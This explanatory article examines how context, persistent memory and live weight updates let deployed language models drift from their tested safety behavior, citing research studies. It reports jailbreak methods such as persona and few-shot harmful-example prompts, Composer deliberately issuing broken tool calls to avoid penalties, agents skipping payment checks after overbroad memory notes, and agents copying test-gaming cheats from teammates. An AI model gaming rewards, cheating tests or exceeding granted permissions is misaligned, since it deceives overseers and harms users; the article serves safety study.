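# Adaptation in deployment and the limits of safety assurances for language models

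## What do safety assurances for language models rest on?

A large language model is a program that continues a given text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Such models underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, coding assistants, and most AI agents, which carry out longer tasks by running software tools. Before a company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outside evaluators test whether it will, for example, explain how to make a weapon, write malicious code, or mislead the person using it. Developers, customers and regulators rely on the results when they treat the product as safe enough for some purpose. A safety assurance is a justified claim that a system's risk is acceptable under stated conditions.

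Most use of a language model comes after its safety tests, and the company usually doesn't change the model itself in between. But the text a model receives in use can differ a great deal from anything it was tested on, and that text affects what the model does. For this reason, some researchers have argued that each new context in effect creates a new system.

### Weights and context

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. During training, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the right token more likely. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. Safety training is the part of this later stage that concerns harm. For instance, it makes the model more likely to refuse a request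 for malware. It adjusts the same weights as the rest of training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the weights that produce safe behavior are not separated from those that produce capabilities.

The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. It typically opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company running the product and which the user often never sees. The conversation so far comes next, along with any documents the user has attached, the results of tools such as web search, and perhaps notes from earlier conversations. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. A session is a stretch of interaction within one context window, and a new session starts with a fresh one.

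A language model can pick up a task from examples in its context. If a prompt contains the lines "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", followed by "Peru:", a capable model will continue with "Lima" without being instructed to name capitals. This is an example of in-context learning, a change in how a model performs or behaves that comes from its context, with no change to its weights.

In the capitals case, the model already had the facts from training, and the examples only indicated which ones to use. Context can also carry information that is new to the model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts such as the existence of "Zorvathine", a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and questioned a small open model from the Qwen3 family about them. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others needed it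 as a step in reasoning, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. With the same weights, the model got 4% of the questions right without the relevant fact in the prompt and 91% with it. The grading was lenient and gave credit for answers that contained the fact but missed the point of the question.

Researchers do not agree on how in-context learning works. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) describe two competing accounts in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*. In the first, the model matches the prompt to patterns it learned in training. In the second, training has produced something like a learning algorithm inside the model, which then runs on the prompt. Each account explains some of the experimental results, which come mostly from simple tasks. Under either account, safety is hard to assure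 because the mechanism is not understood well enough to predict easily how a new context will affect the model's behavior.

### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

Most language models reach the public through a sequence of four steps, and each step supports a different part of the eventual claim.

Training gives a reason to expect certain behavior. If the developer has rewarded a model thousands of times for refusing dangerous requests, the model probably tends to refuse them, but this expectation still needs checking.

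The developer next freezes the model, which means it stops changing the weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative calls this step "easy to miss" and argues that the whole arrangement depends on it. In its account, a government safety institute receives a model, runs a set of tests, and writes a report, and the developer then releases the model or holds it back. The report's findings apply to the released model because freezing keeps it identical to the tested one, though freezing provides no evidence about whether the model is safe.

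The findings behind safety assurances come from evaluations. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, lists the usual methods: benchmarks of single questions, longer conversations, tests of the model as an agent with tools, and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behavior. Evaluators run these on the version intended for release. They often also test versions without the safety training, or with extra training, to learn what the model could do if its safeguards were removed.

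Developers then release the model to users, generally with some monitoring, such as filters that scan inputs and outputs. They calibrate these monitors on pre-release results, so the monitoring also depends on the deployed system resembling the tested one.

Developers still update their products. A developer may collect feedback for months, train a new version on it, test that version and swap it in. But the change comes in discrete steps, with an evaluation between one version and the next. Much of the paperwork for a release depends on this arrangement. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating compressed models after release, lists a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off, all of which refer to one specific set of stored numbers. The paper concludes that the main drawback of letting a deployed model learn is the loss of that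 certification, ahead of the computing required. Similarly, an analysis in Lawfare notes that models that changed meaningfully with use would first of all create problems for regulations that treat a model as an identifiable product with fixed capacities.

### Three ways a released system can adapt

A product's behavior can change even when its model's weights are frozen. Deployment-time adaptation is any change in a system's behavior after release that results from its use. Pacchiardi and colleagues divide it into three levels according to where the change is stored, and call all three "continual learning". The Oxford Martin essay uses that term only for changes to the weights.

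At the first level, a model adapts within a session, as practically every chatbot and agent does. The context grows with each turn, and later answers depend on earlier ones. If a user complains that an answer was too long, the model can shorten the next one, but the improvement disappears once the complaint is no longer in the context. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes this point about feedback in general.

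The second level adds a store that outlasts the session. The system writes text or data to it and later reads some of it back, while the weights stay fixed. Examples include persistent memory in chatbots, files of instructions that an agent keeps for itself, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the context. Stored text affects an answer only when the system brings it into the context, so the second level works through the first.

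Memory across conversations is also common now. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. The newer version continually updates a summary of what it holds. By OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, adherence to users' stored preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. According to Syracuse University, Anthropic brought Claude's memory to all users, free and paid, in March 2026. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the feature is on by default for individual plans and off for organizations until an owner enables it. Claude saves topics during a chat, so a deadline changed in one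 conversation is already updated in the next.

OpenAI's temporary chats and Anthropic's incognito chats add nothing to memory, and OpenAI turns off its newer memory by default in healthcare and other regulated workspaces. At both companies, a memory can remain after the user deletes the ordinary chat it came from, and the user has to delete that memory separately.

At the third level, the weights themselves change in response to use, but S&P Global (2026) reports that weights stay frozen in most deployments of generative AI. It also describes Nvidia research on a technique that keeps training a model on the text it is reading. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training tends to overwrite what the model learned earlier.

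O'Neill and colleagues also measured this by training twenty invented facts into a model one after another, then asking about the first nineteen. Under strict grading, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly when the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and 46% when it used 24 varied examples per fact. A further experiment traced most of the difference to the later updates. Switching the later facts from repetition to varied examples raised retention of an earlier fact by 37.6 percentage points, while changing the training for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. So whether something survives in the weights can depend mainly on later training. These were small models learning isolated facts, and the experiment did not test whether refusals erode in the same way. The Oxford Martin essay raises that worry, on the grounds that refusals are stored in the same weights.

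Weight updates are also hard to reverse, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights the way one can delete a harmful document from a store. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes routine weight updates as a problem of trust as much as of tools, and lists data poisoning, privacy and rollback among the open questions.

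The main exception comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of real interactions, converts users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and ships it if the results are good. This looks most like the ordinary four steps run very fast. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases from the third level, and each Composer version is tested before anyone uses it.

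Even so, training on live use produced behavior that Cursor had not intended. At first the company discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool, and the model learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later, it also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize code it never wrote. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

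### A notation for the state of a system

A formula makes the differences between the levels easier to keep track of. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat a system's output as a random draw that depends on the user's query and on the system's internal state. In symbols, the output *y* comes from the distribution

p(y | z, x),

which reads "the probability of *y*, given state *z* and query *x*". The state has three parts: the context that was in place before the query, the contents of any memory store, and the weights. After each turn the state may change, depending on the query, the output and whatever came back from outside, such as the result of a web search. First-level adaptation changes the context part of *z* and ends with the session. The second level changes the store, and the third changes the weights.

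Suppose two people type "Suggest a restaurant for tonight" into the same product, and one of them has a stored note that she is vegetarian. The query *x* and the weights are the same for both, but *z* differs, so their answers come from different distributions. If memory is off and both start new sessions with the same system prompt and nothing else in the context, *z* is the same too. They may still get different suggestions because the output is a random draw, but any given suggestion has the same probability for both.

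In the four-step sequence, "frozen" describes the weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues use it for a whole system whose *z* never changes, so its distribution of outputs depends only on *x*, for every user and at any date. A system with frozen weights and no memory starts every user's session from the same *z*, but *z* changes as soon as the conversation starts. Most current chatbots have frozen weights but are not frozen systems in Pacchiardi and colleagues' sense.

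### Assurance, safety cases and coverage

Anwar and colleagues call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, which depends partly on how people deploy and use it. They call it aligned if it is "trying" to do what its developer intends. An aligned system can still do damage through incompetence, and limited access can keep a system from doing much damage whether or not it is aligned. The paper uses "assurance" for any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. The definition of a safety assurance given earlier is narrower, because it requires a claim about risk and the conditions under which the claim holds. For example, an assurance for a model that answers questions about a bank's opening hours does not extend to the same model once it can move money.

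A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use in a specified setting. Test results are usually part of the evidence, and the argument has to include reasons why they are relevant to that setting.

That explanation depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the contexts used in testing represent the deployment context. The deployment context is the kinds of context that a particular product, user or organization actually gives the model. Running many tests does not guarantee good coverage. Suppose evaluators ask ten thousand single questions of a model with an empty memory, while the product's users mostly hold long conversations with a model that has a year of stored notes. Coverage is poor despite the large sample, because every test used values of *z* that few users will ever have.

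In older branches of engineering, theory reduces the number of conditions that have to be tested. Engineers can vouch for a bridge under loads that nobody has yet put on it because they understand how its materials behave. Anwar and colleagues compare language models with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and argue that evaluations alone may not be enough for such complex systems. Until there is a comparable theory of how a model responds to its context, most of the evidence has to come from testing the model in different contexts.

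## Does a new context make a different system?

If most evidence about a language model has to come from tests in particular contexts, a lot depends on whether a result from one context holds in another. The argument that it may not runs as follows:

1. A model with fixed weights has a family of behaviors, one for each context.
2. A safety assessment samples only a few members of that family.
3. In-context learning is useful because the members differ.
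4. Therefore, evidence about the tested members need not hold for the others.

The family of distributions in premise 1 exists by definition. Fixing the weights leaves the rest of the state *z* free to vary, and each value of *z* gives a distribution of outputs, p(y | z, x). A model that ignored its context would also have such a family, though all its members would be identical.

### Context as a change of weights

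Recent mathematical work supports a more literal reading of "a different system", in which adding context has the same effect as changing the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one block of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from the context into the list of numbers that represents the current token. A feedforward network then processes the result, first multiplying it by a weight matrix *W*.

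Let *a* be the attention layer's output without some piece of context, and *a + d* its output with it. Adding the context changes the result of the multiplication from *Wa* to *W(a + d)*. Leaving the context out and changing the matrix gives exactly the same numbers:

(W + ΔW)a = W(a + d), where ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

This works because aᵀa equals ‖a‖², so multiplying ΔW by *a* gives *Wd*. The full result also covers stacks of blocks. In a ten-layer transformer that had learned linear regression (fitting a linear rule to examples), the two calculations differed by about one millionth. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version of the result for a block modeled on Google's Gemma models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every token position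 and to later blocks.

However, ΔW depends on the token the model is processing, so a context does not correspond exactly to any one retrained model. Dherin and colleagues could only approximate a context with a single fixed weight change, and they tested this on a one-layer model. The algebra also holds for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. It therefore shows that adding a context can be described as changing the weights and leaving the context out, but not how much behavior differs between two contexts. If a piece of context has no effect on the attention output, *d* and ΔW are both zero.

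### How few contexts do tests cover?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible contexts of just ten tokens, so premise 2 holds on counting alone. But nearly all of those contexts are gibberish, and many of the rest would not change the answer to a given question, so a small, well-chosen sample could be enough.

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) gives a better reason for concern. According to its review of current practice, most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses and leave out the user, the interface and the purpose of the conversation.

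### Usefulness and vulnerability

Premise 3 is hard to dispute, since a model that gave everyone the same answer whatever documents they attached would be of little use. But usefulness only requires the model's work on tasks to vary. In principle, a model could adapt its subject, format and tone to each context and still always refuse to help build a weapon.

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that this separation is difficult because the same mechanism produces both the flexibility and the vulnerability. He accepts that safety training and system prompts work fairly well in ordinary use, but he is concerned about prompts written to defeat them. Experiments, mostly on toy models, suggest that in-context learning works like a temporary round of training. Real training can remove safety behavior with very little data. In one experiment he cites, training on 100 harmful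 question-and-answer pairs made a model break its rules in over 99% of later tests. If examples in a prompt act similarly, they should be able to undo safety training for as long as they remain in the context. Millière cites work in which a few examples of harmful answers led models to comply with new harmful requests. He expects longer context windows to increase the danger because they leave room for more examples.

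This explanation fits attacks that use examples better than attacks that use only instructions. In one well-known prompt, the user asked a chatbot to play their late grandmother, who used to recite at bedtime the steps for making napalm. The prompt contained no examples for the model to learn from. Millière hypothesizes that in such cases, adopting a persona switches the model to a different internal objective.

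In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, Millière (2025) emphasizes another cause, which the 2023 paper had treated as an additional factor. He argues that many attacks set one norm against another, as the grandmother prompt sets helpfulness against harmlessness. People can stop and consider which norm matters more, but he argues that safety training gives models only shallow habits of response, and that the reasoning models available when he wrote had not solved the problem. If he is right, better reasoning about norms might reduce the vulnerability while leaving in-context learning intact. The trade-off between usefulness and safety would then be less fundamental than the 2023 paper suggests.

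### Does the conclusion follow?

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it shows only that results might not hold in a new context. Current practice relies on results carrying over from evaluation to deployment. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) describes this as assuming that a model's policy, or rule for choosing actions, is sufficiently similar in both. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes it as assuming that performance in tests puts an upper limit on risk in deployment. Both warn that the assumption fails if a model can recognize a test and behaves differently outside it.

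Safety behavior sometimes carries over to new contexts. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model trained to respect limits on its permissions also committed fewer profitable violations on new tasks, including ones with different documents and tools. Training used a single overall allowance, but the effect extended to separate allowances for each account. When the experimenters expanded the permissions, the model used them, so it had learned more than general caution. Because authorization kept the same underlying meaning in the new settings, these results are evidence only about closely related contexts.

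*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) offers a way to test for failures of transfer. Each scenario appears twice, the second time with an update that changes which action is best. The two versions receive separate scores because a model can do well on the original by following a fixed rule and then keep following it when it no longer applies.

### Three claims an assurance might make

How much the argument weakens an assurance depends on what is being assured. Let r(c) be the probability that a model's response in context *c* is harmful, and let ε be the highest acceptable probability.

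| Claim | In symbols | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in this context | r(c) ≤ ε for one stated *c* | Repeated responses sampled in that context |
| Safe on average | The mean of r(c) over a stated distribution of contexts is ≤ ε | Contexts drawn at random from the distribution, and reasons to think it matches real use |
| Safe in every context | r(c) ≤ ε for every *c* in a stated set | An argument that covers untested contexts, such as a proof or a hard restriction on what the system can do |

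A system that is safe in every context in a set is also safe on average across that set, but it can be safe on average and still be very unsafe in one context. Suppose one of the thousand schools using a tutoring app uploads course material that makes the app give harmful answers half the time. If the app is otherwise harmless and all schools use it equally, 0.05% of its answers are harmful overall, even though the rate for pupils at that school is 50%.

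Anwar and colleagues suggest that claims about a stated set of inputs take the form "model *f* has capability *g* over domain *A*," meaning that *f* behaves approximately like *g* on every input in *A*. Tests on a finite number of inputs cannot establish this without further support, such as evidence that behavior changes smoothly between tested inputs.

Consider how the three claims apply when a developer supplies the same weights to three customers.

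A company building a tutoring app writes a system prompt restricting it to school chemistry and turns memory off. Strictly speaking, a claim about one context covers only the model's next response, because the student's reply creates a new context. The company therefore probably wants a claim about the model's average behavior across contexts. To support that claim, it can run a pilot in a representative group of schools, draw conversations at random and have people grade them. If it later adds memory or starts selling to universities, it needs new evidence. The company can also make a few claims about every context, such as that the app never sends email, provided the app has no tool for doing so.

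A coding agent with memory reads files, runs commands and keeps notes. What it reads next week depends partly on what it writes today, so two copies with identical weights can come to behave differently. Estimates of the agent's average behavior therefore have to come from whole histories covering many sessions, and histories from one firm's code may be poor evidence about behavior on another's. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* contrasts two notes that an agent might save. One records which folder certain reports belong in. The other records the agent's conclusion that "people" includes some animals or AIs, which would change how it applies an unaltered instruction to be helpful to people. The second example is a thought experiment, and the essay proposes testing for such effects in simple text-based environments.

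An application programming interface (API) lets other companies' software call the model directly, with whatever context they supply. The developer can measure past traffic, but the mix of requests may change as soon as a large customer launches a product. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a similar difficulty in car engineering, where standards allow engineers to analyze a component separately from its use. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that manufacturers might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle, or in some combination. Covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analyzing an actual design, and an API has far more possible uses than a motor.

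Sometimes the context does not contain the information needed to tell whether a response is harmful. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a phishing email, which can be an ordinary message about a deadline that links to a malicious web page the model never sees. A model could reliably refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write any emails. The essay recognizes a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or its setting. For a model offered through a bare API, safety claims that cover every context make most sense for outputs that are harmful in any context.

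### What would make new contexts predictable?

Without a good theory of in-context learning, Anwar and colleagues warn, a new prompt might unexpectedly bring out a dangerous capability or bypass a safeguard. In 2024 they posed eight groups of research questions:

- Can the existing theories, pattern-matching and a learned learning algorithm, explain everything that in-context learning does?
- How does it resemble and differ from other kinds of learning?
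- Which learning algorithms can transformers carry out in context?
- Which simplified settings would be realistic enough to study and still tractable?
- Which functions can a model learn from its context, and how does training affect this?
- Can researchers find a general explanation by examining models' internal workings?
- Which properties of large text collections cause in-context learning to appear?
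- How do design and training choices affect it, and could developers use them to adjust its strength?

Dherin and colleagues have since made progress on comparing in-context learning with ordinary training. They gave a small transformer more and more examples in its context, and separately trained its weights on the same examples. Test error fell similarly in both cases, and the weight changes implied by the context pointed in similar directions to the real ones. For a simplified attention layer with specially chosen weights, they proved that in-context learning equals one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. These results concern linear regression, which Anwar and colleagues had already called too simple a setting to be a reliable guide to real language models.

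Researchers have proved that prompts can make some transformers approximate a very wide range of functions, but the proofs rely on hand-built weights and unrealistically long prompts. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a result closer to what evaluators need, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues (2025) that predicts how a language model's behavior shifts as evidence accumulates in its context. None of this work identifies which training choices would make a model's safety behavior less sensitive to context.

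### Is memory a kind of learning?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Fazl Barez sharply distinguishes memory from learning. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads a file, he argues, it is looking something up. Its weights stay the same, so an evaluation of them remains valid until the developer's next update.

He contrasts this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change with use. Users sometimes object to its refusals, for example by saying they are security professionals, and some of these objections are legitimate. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, and the results of the original refusal test will no longer describe its behavior.

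Pacchiardi and colleagues also count context and memory as continual learning, because either can change how a model answers a query. They note that current models' safety behavior already erodes within single sessions. Barez co-authored the paper and Pacchiardi commented on a draft of the essay, so these are not rival camps.

Much of the disagreement is about what an evaluation describes. Barez is right that memory leaves an evaluation valid if it describes a set of weights, but memory can make it out of date if it describes how a product treats its users. Suppose CodeBot, which has frozen weights and a memory, saves a note that a user tests security systems for a living. It might then answer questions about exploits that it would have refused before.

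Barez's distinction still matters in practice. The note affects one account, and a person can read and delete it. After an incident, investigators who have kept the full context can rerun the same weights on it. Deleting the note is a less complete fix if the agent has already copied its conclusion into other notes or files.

### "It is only input"

The strongest objection to this argument is that it applies to all software. A spreadsheet gives different results for different figures, but we don't call it a new spreadsheet each time the figures change. Engineers certify software for aircraft and medical devices even though its output varies with its input. A language model with frozen weights might even fit the medical regulators' idea of a "locked" algorithm, which always gives the same result for the same input, if its whole context counts as input and the developer removes the randomness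 from its outputs.

This is a good reason not to take the phrase "a different system" too seriously. But it does not show that evidence carries over from one context to another, and traditional safety engineering does not assume that it does. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that needs a separate safety case for each of two workplaces. In a care home, engineers would limit the force it can use on frail residents. In a factory, the most important control may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

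Certification also relies on features that language models have to a lesser degree than ordinary software. One is a specification that defines the right output for each input. Anyone can check whether a program has sorted a list correctly, and a mathematician can prove that the program works on every list. No document defines the right response to every conversation, and the phishing example shows that the right response may depend on facts outside the conversation. The difference is partly one of degree, since image classifiers also lack a complete specification, and developers can specify some narrow rules for language models, such as never deleting a file without confirmation.

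Software engineers also try to keep instructions separate from data. A payroll program should treat an employee's name as a name, even if someone types a command into that field. A language model reads the system prompt, the user's request and a retrieved web page as one sequence of tokens, so text on a web page can act as an instruction to an agent that reads it. Anwar and colleagues list the lack of robust privilege levels within that input as an open problem. Web browsers also run code from the pages they load, but that code is written in a language with defined rules, and a browser's designers can restrict what it may access. Natural language has no such rules, so restrictions on a language model have to rely more on the tools and permissions around it.

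One input to a language model can change its response to every later one. A sentence near the start of a session can affect the rest of it, and a stored note can affect sessions months later. Databases and settings menus also carry information forward, but their designers decide what each stored value can influence. Changing the currency in an accounting program, for example, should not affect who can approve payments. Nobody has set such limits on what a saved sentence can influence in a language model, so testers have to find out by trying the sentence with requests that might follow.

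## How much does context change safety-relevant behavior?

Researchers have tested the effect of context with several kinds of text, including examples of bad advice, notes from earlier sessions and the work of other agents. In each experiment, they keep the weights fixed and count how often the model does something unsafe in two different contexts, which gives an estimate of r(c), as defined above, for each. The same change of context shifts r(c) by close to 100 percentage points in some models and has no effect in others.

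### Examples of bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous medical advice and praising Nazis in conversations unrelated to programming. This effect, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior on many other subjects, is called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues (2026) produced the effect without any training. When they put narrow examples of harmful answers in the context, models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The researchers attributed this to a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that telling models to prioritize the context made the misalignment worse.

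Such prompts expose the model to harmful text and present that text as the assistant's own answers, which encourages the model to continue in the same way. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these effects. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports, either as examples of the assistant's answers or as excerpts from documents. They then asked it 64 questions and had another model grade the replies.

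Misaligned replies were 30.0 percentage points more common with the finance examples than with the finance documents, and 31.6 points more common with the sports examples than with the sports documents. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap also held on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. One of these questions was about loneliness after moving abroad. After the examples, the model recommended cutting off the person's social support to force them to adapt, whereas after the documents it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

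Further tests showed that the effect required both harmful advice and a request to continue in the same style. Together, they produced misaligned replies 54% of the time. Harmless advice with the same request produced none, and harmful advice without the request produced almost none. Ordinary instruction-following could explain this, since the model was asked to continue the bad behavior.

The result also depended heavily on the model. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 11 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer contexts because the model refused more often. Millière expected longer contexts to make attacks that use examples more dangerous, but he was concerned with compliance with harmful requests, while this experiment measured answers to harmless ones.

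Context can also bring out misalignment that training has left in the weights. Researchers have tried to prevent emergent misalignment, for instance by mixing harmless data into training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the resulting models can look aligned on standard questions but still misbehave when a question contains cues from the original training data. An evaluator who didn't know about those cues could easily miss the problem.

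### Notes from earlier sessions

Some agents save lessons from their work and consult them later. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when this kind of self-improvement has unintended harmful results. One of their agents, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarized the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them without the summaries and 54.4% with the summaries in its context. The share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the lost refusals led to working harmful code. Because the comparison was with no memory, it is unclear whether the strategies themselves weakened the refusals or whether any long text about coding would have done the same.

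In another experiment, a customer-service agent kept a record of its actions and the ratings that customers gave it. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it on ten requests. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The test at round 50 gave no warning. But this was one scenario with one model, and ten requests are too few to measure the drop precisely.

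Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases by hand, each with a history of rewarded shortcuts and a new request that called for a different approach. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on 11 newer models. The two teams overlap, so this was not an independent replication. The table gives the range across ten of these models. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses in any domain, with or without memory.

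| Domain | Unsafe responses without memory | Unsafe responses with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% |
| Service | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% |

The 40 cases are spread over four domains, so a single case moves a domain's figure by about ten points. That cannot explain the changes in service and medicine, which are far too large. In sales, most models often behaved badly even without memory, so memory was only part of the cause. Claude's perfect score applied only to this test. When agents wrote software tools and reused them in sensitive tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced an unsafe result in 40% of cases.

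The researchers wrote the memories in those 40 cases, but in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own. A user asked for a minor chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and told the agent that it didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. The agent finished the chore and saved a note. In a new session, the agent received the note and a high-stakes task, such as a large payment, in which a check would have revealed a problem. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66–81% of trials and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task.

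Part of the problem came from how the agents wrote the notes. A grading model rated 93% of a sample of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, often because the agents had turned permission for one chore into a standing rule. Better note-taking would not be enough to solve the problem, because the two models still skipped the check in 10–60% of trials when the researchers supplied the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note.

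Counting an agent's errors over time can't show whether risk grows as memory accumulates, because the agent's work may also be getting harder. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with an Enron employee's mailbox. Violations accumulated as the agent worked through the emails, but the same happened to an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. They counted only violations that the agent avoided when it had no memory.

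In two simulated offices, the rate rose to roughly 30–50% for memory systems that searched far back, but stayed around 10–20% for a system that kept only recent exchanges. Shuffling the earlier interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. This rise was gradual, unlike the sudden change at round 60, where one incident seems to have been decisive. An evaluator may need to look for both kinds of change.

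The evidence on how to design safer memory is mixed. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that safety declined most in agents that retrieved detailed personal memories and least in one that stored more abstract memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations in systems that often retrieved summaries, because a summary can merge facts about different people. The first result concerns compliance with harmful requests and the second mostly concerns information ending up in the wrong reply, so a design that helps with one problem could worsen the other.

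### Work by other agents

Agents that work in teams read one another's output, which becomes part of their context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied what happens when some of that output is dishonest. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Vaid also instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

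When agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

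When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Agents seem to get both permission to cheat and a working method from a cheat in the record, and a rejection removes only the permission.

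Cheating sometimes carried over to a second problem. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

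Vaid registered the designs and predictions before running the experiments, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the results come from one kind of task, and GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for about 80% of the 20,111 agents. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### When behavior should change

In the experiments above, a safe model would have behaved the same way in both contexts, but safety sometimes requires a model to change its behavior. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* tested 12 models on its paired scenarios, using 351 multiple-choice dilemmas. When models first chose the safe action, they chose it again 32.4% of the time after an update made it harmful. On commonsense questions with similar updates, models kept their outdated answer 15.1% of the time.

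Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted how often models would stick with a harmful action after an update. In dilemmas about scarce resources, all 12 models chose correctly more than 90% of the time before the update, but afterward they stuck with the harmful action at rates ranging from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Three of the models also had to predict what the original action would now lead to, and they predicted correctly in 271 of the 320 cases where they chose it anyway, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. Distrust of the update explains some of the failures. Across seven models, saying that the update was unverified raised the failure rate from 25.0% to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 17.2% to 78.1%. Caution about an unverified report is often reasonable, so some of this "brittleness" may be good judgment.

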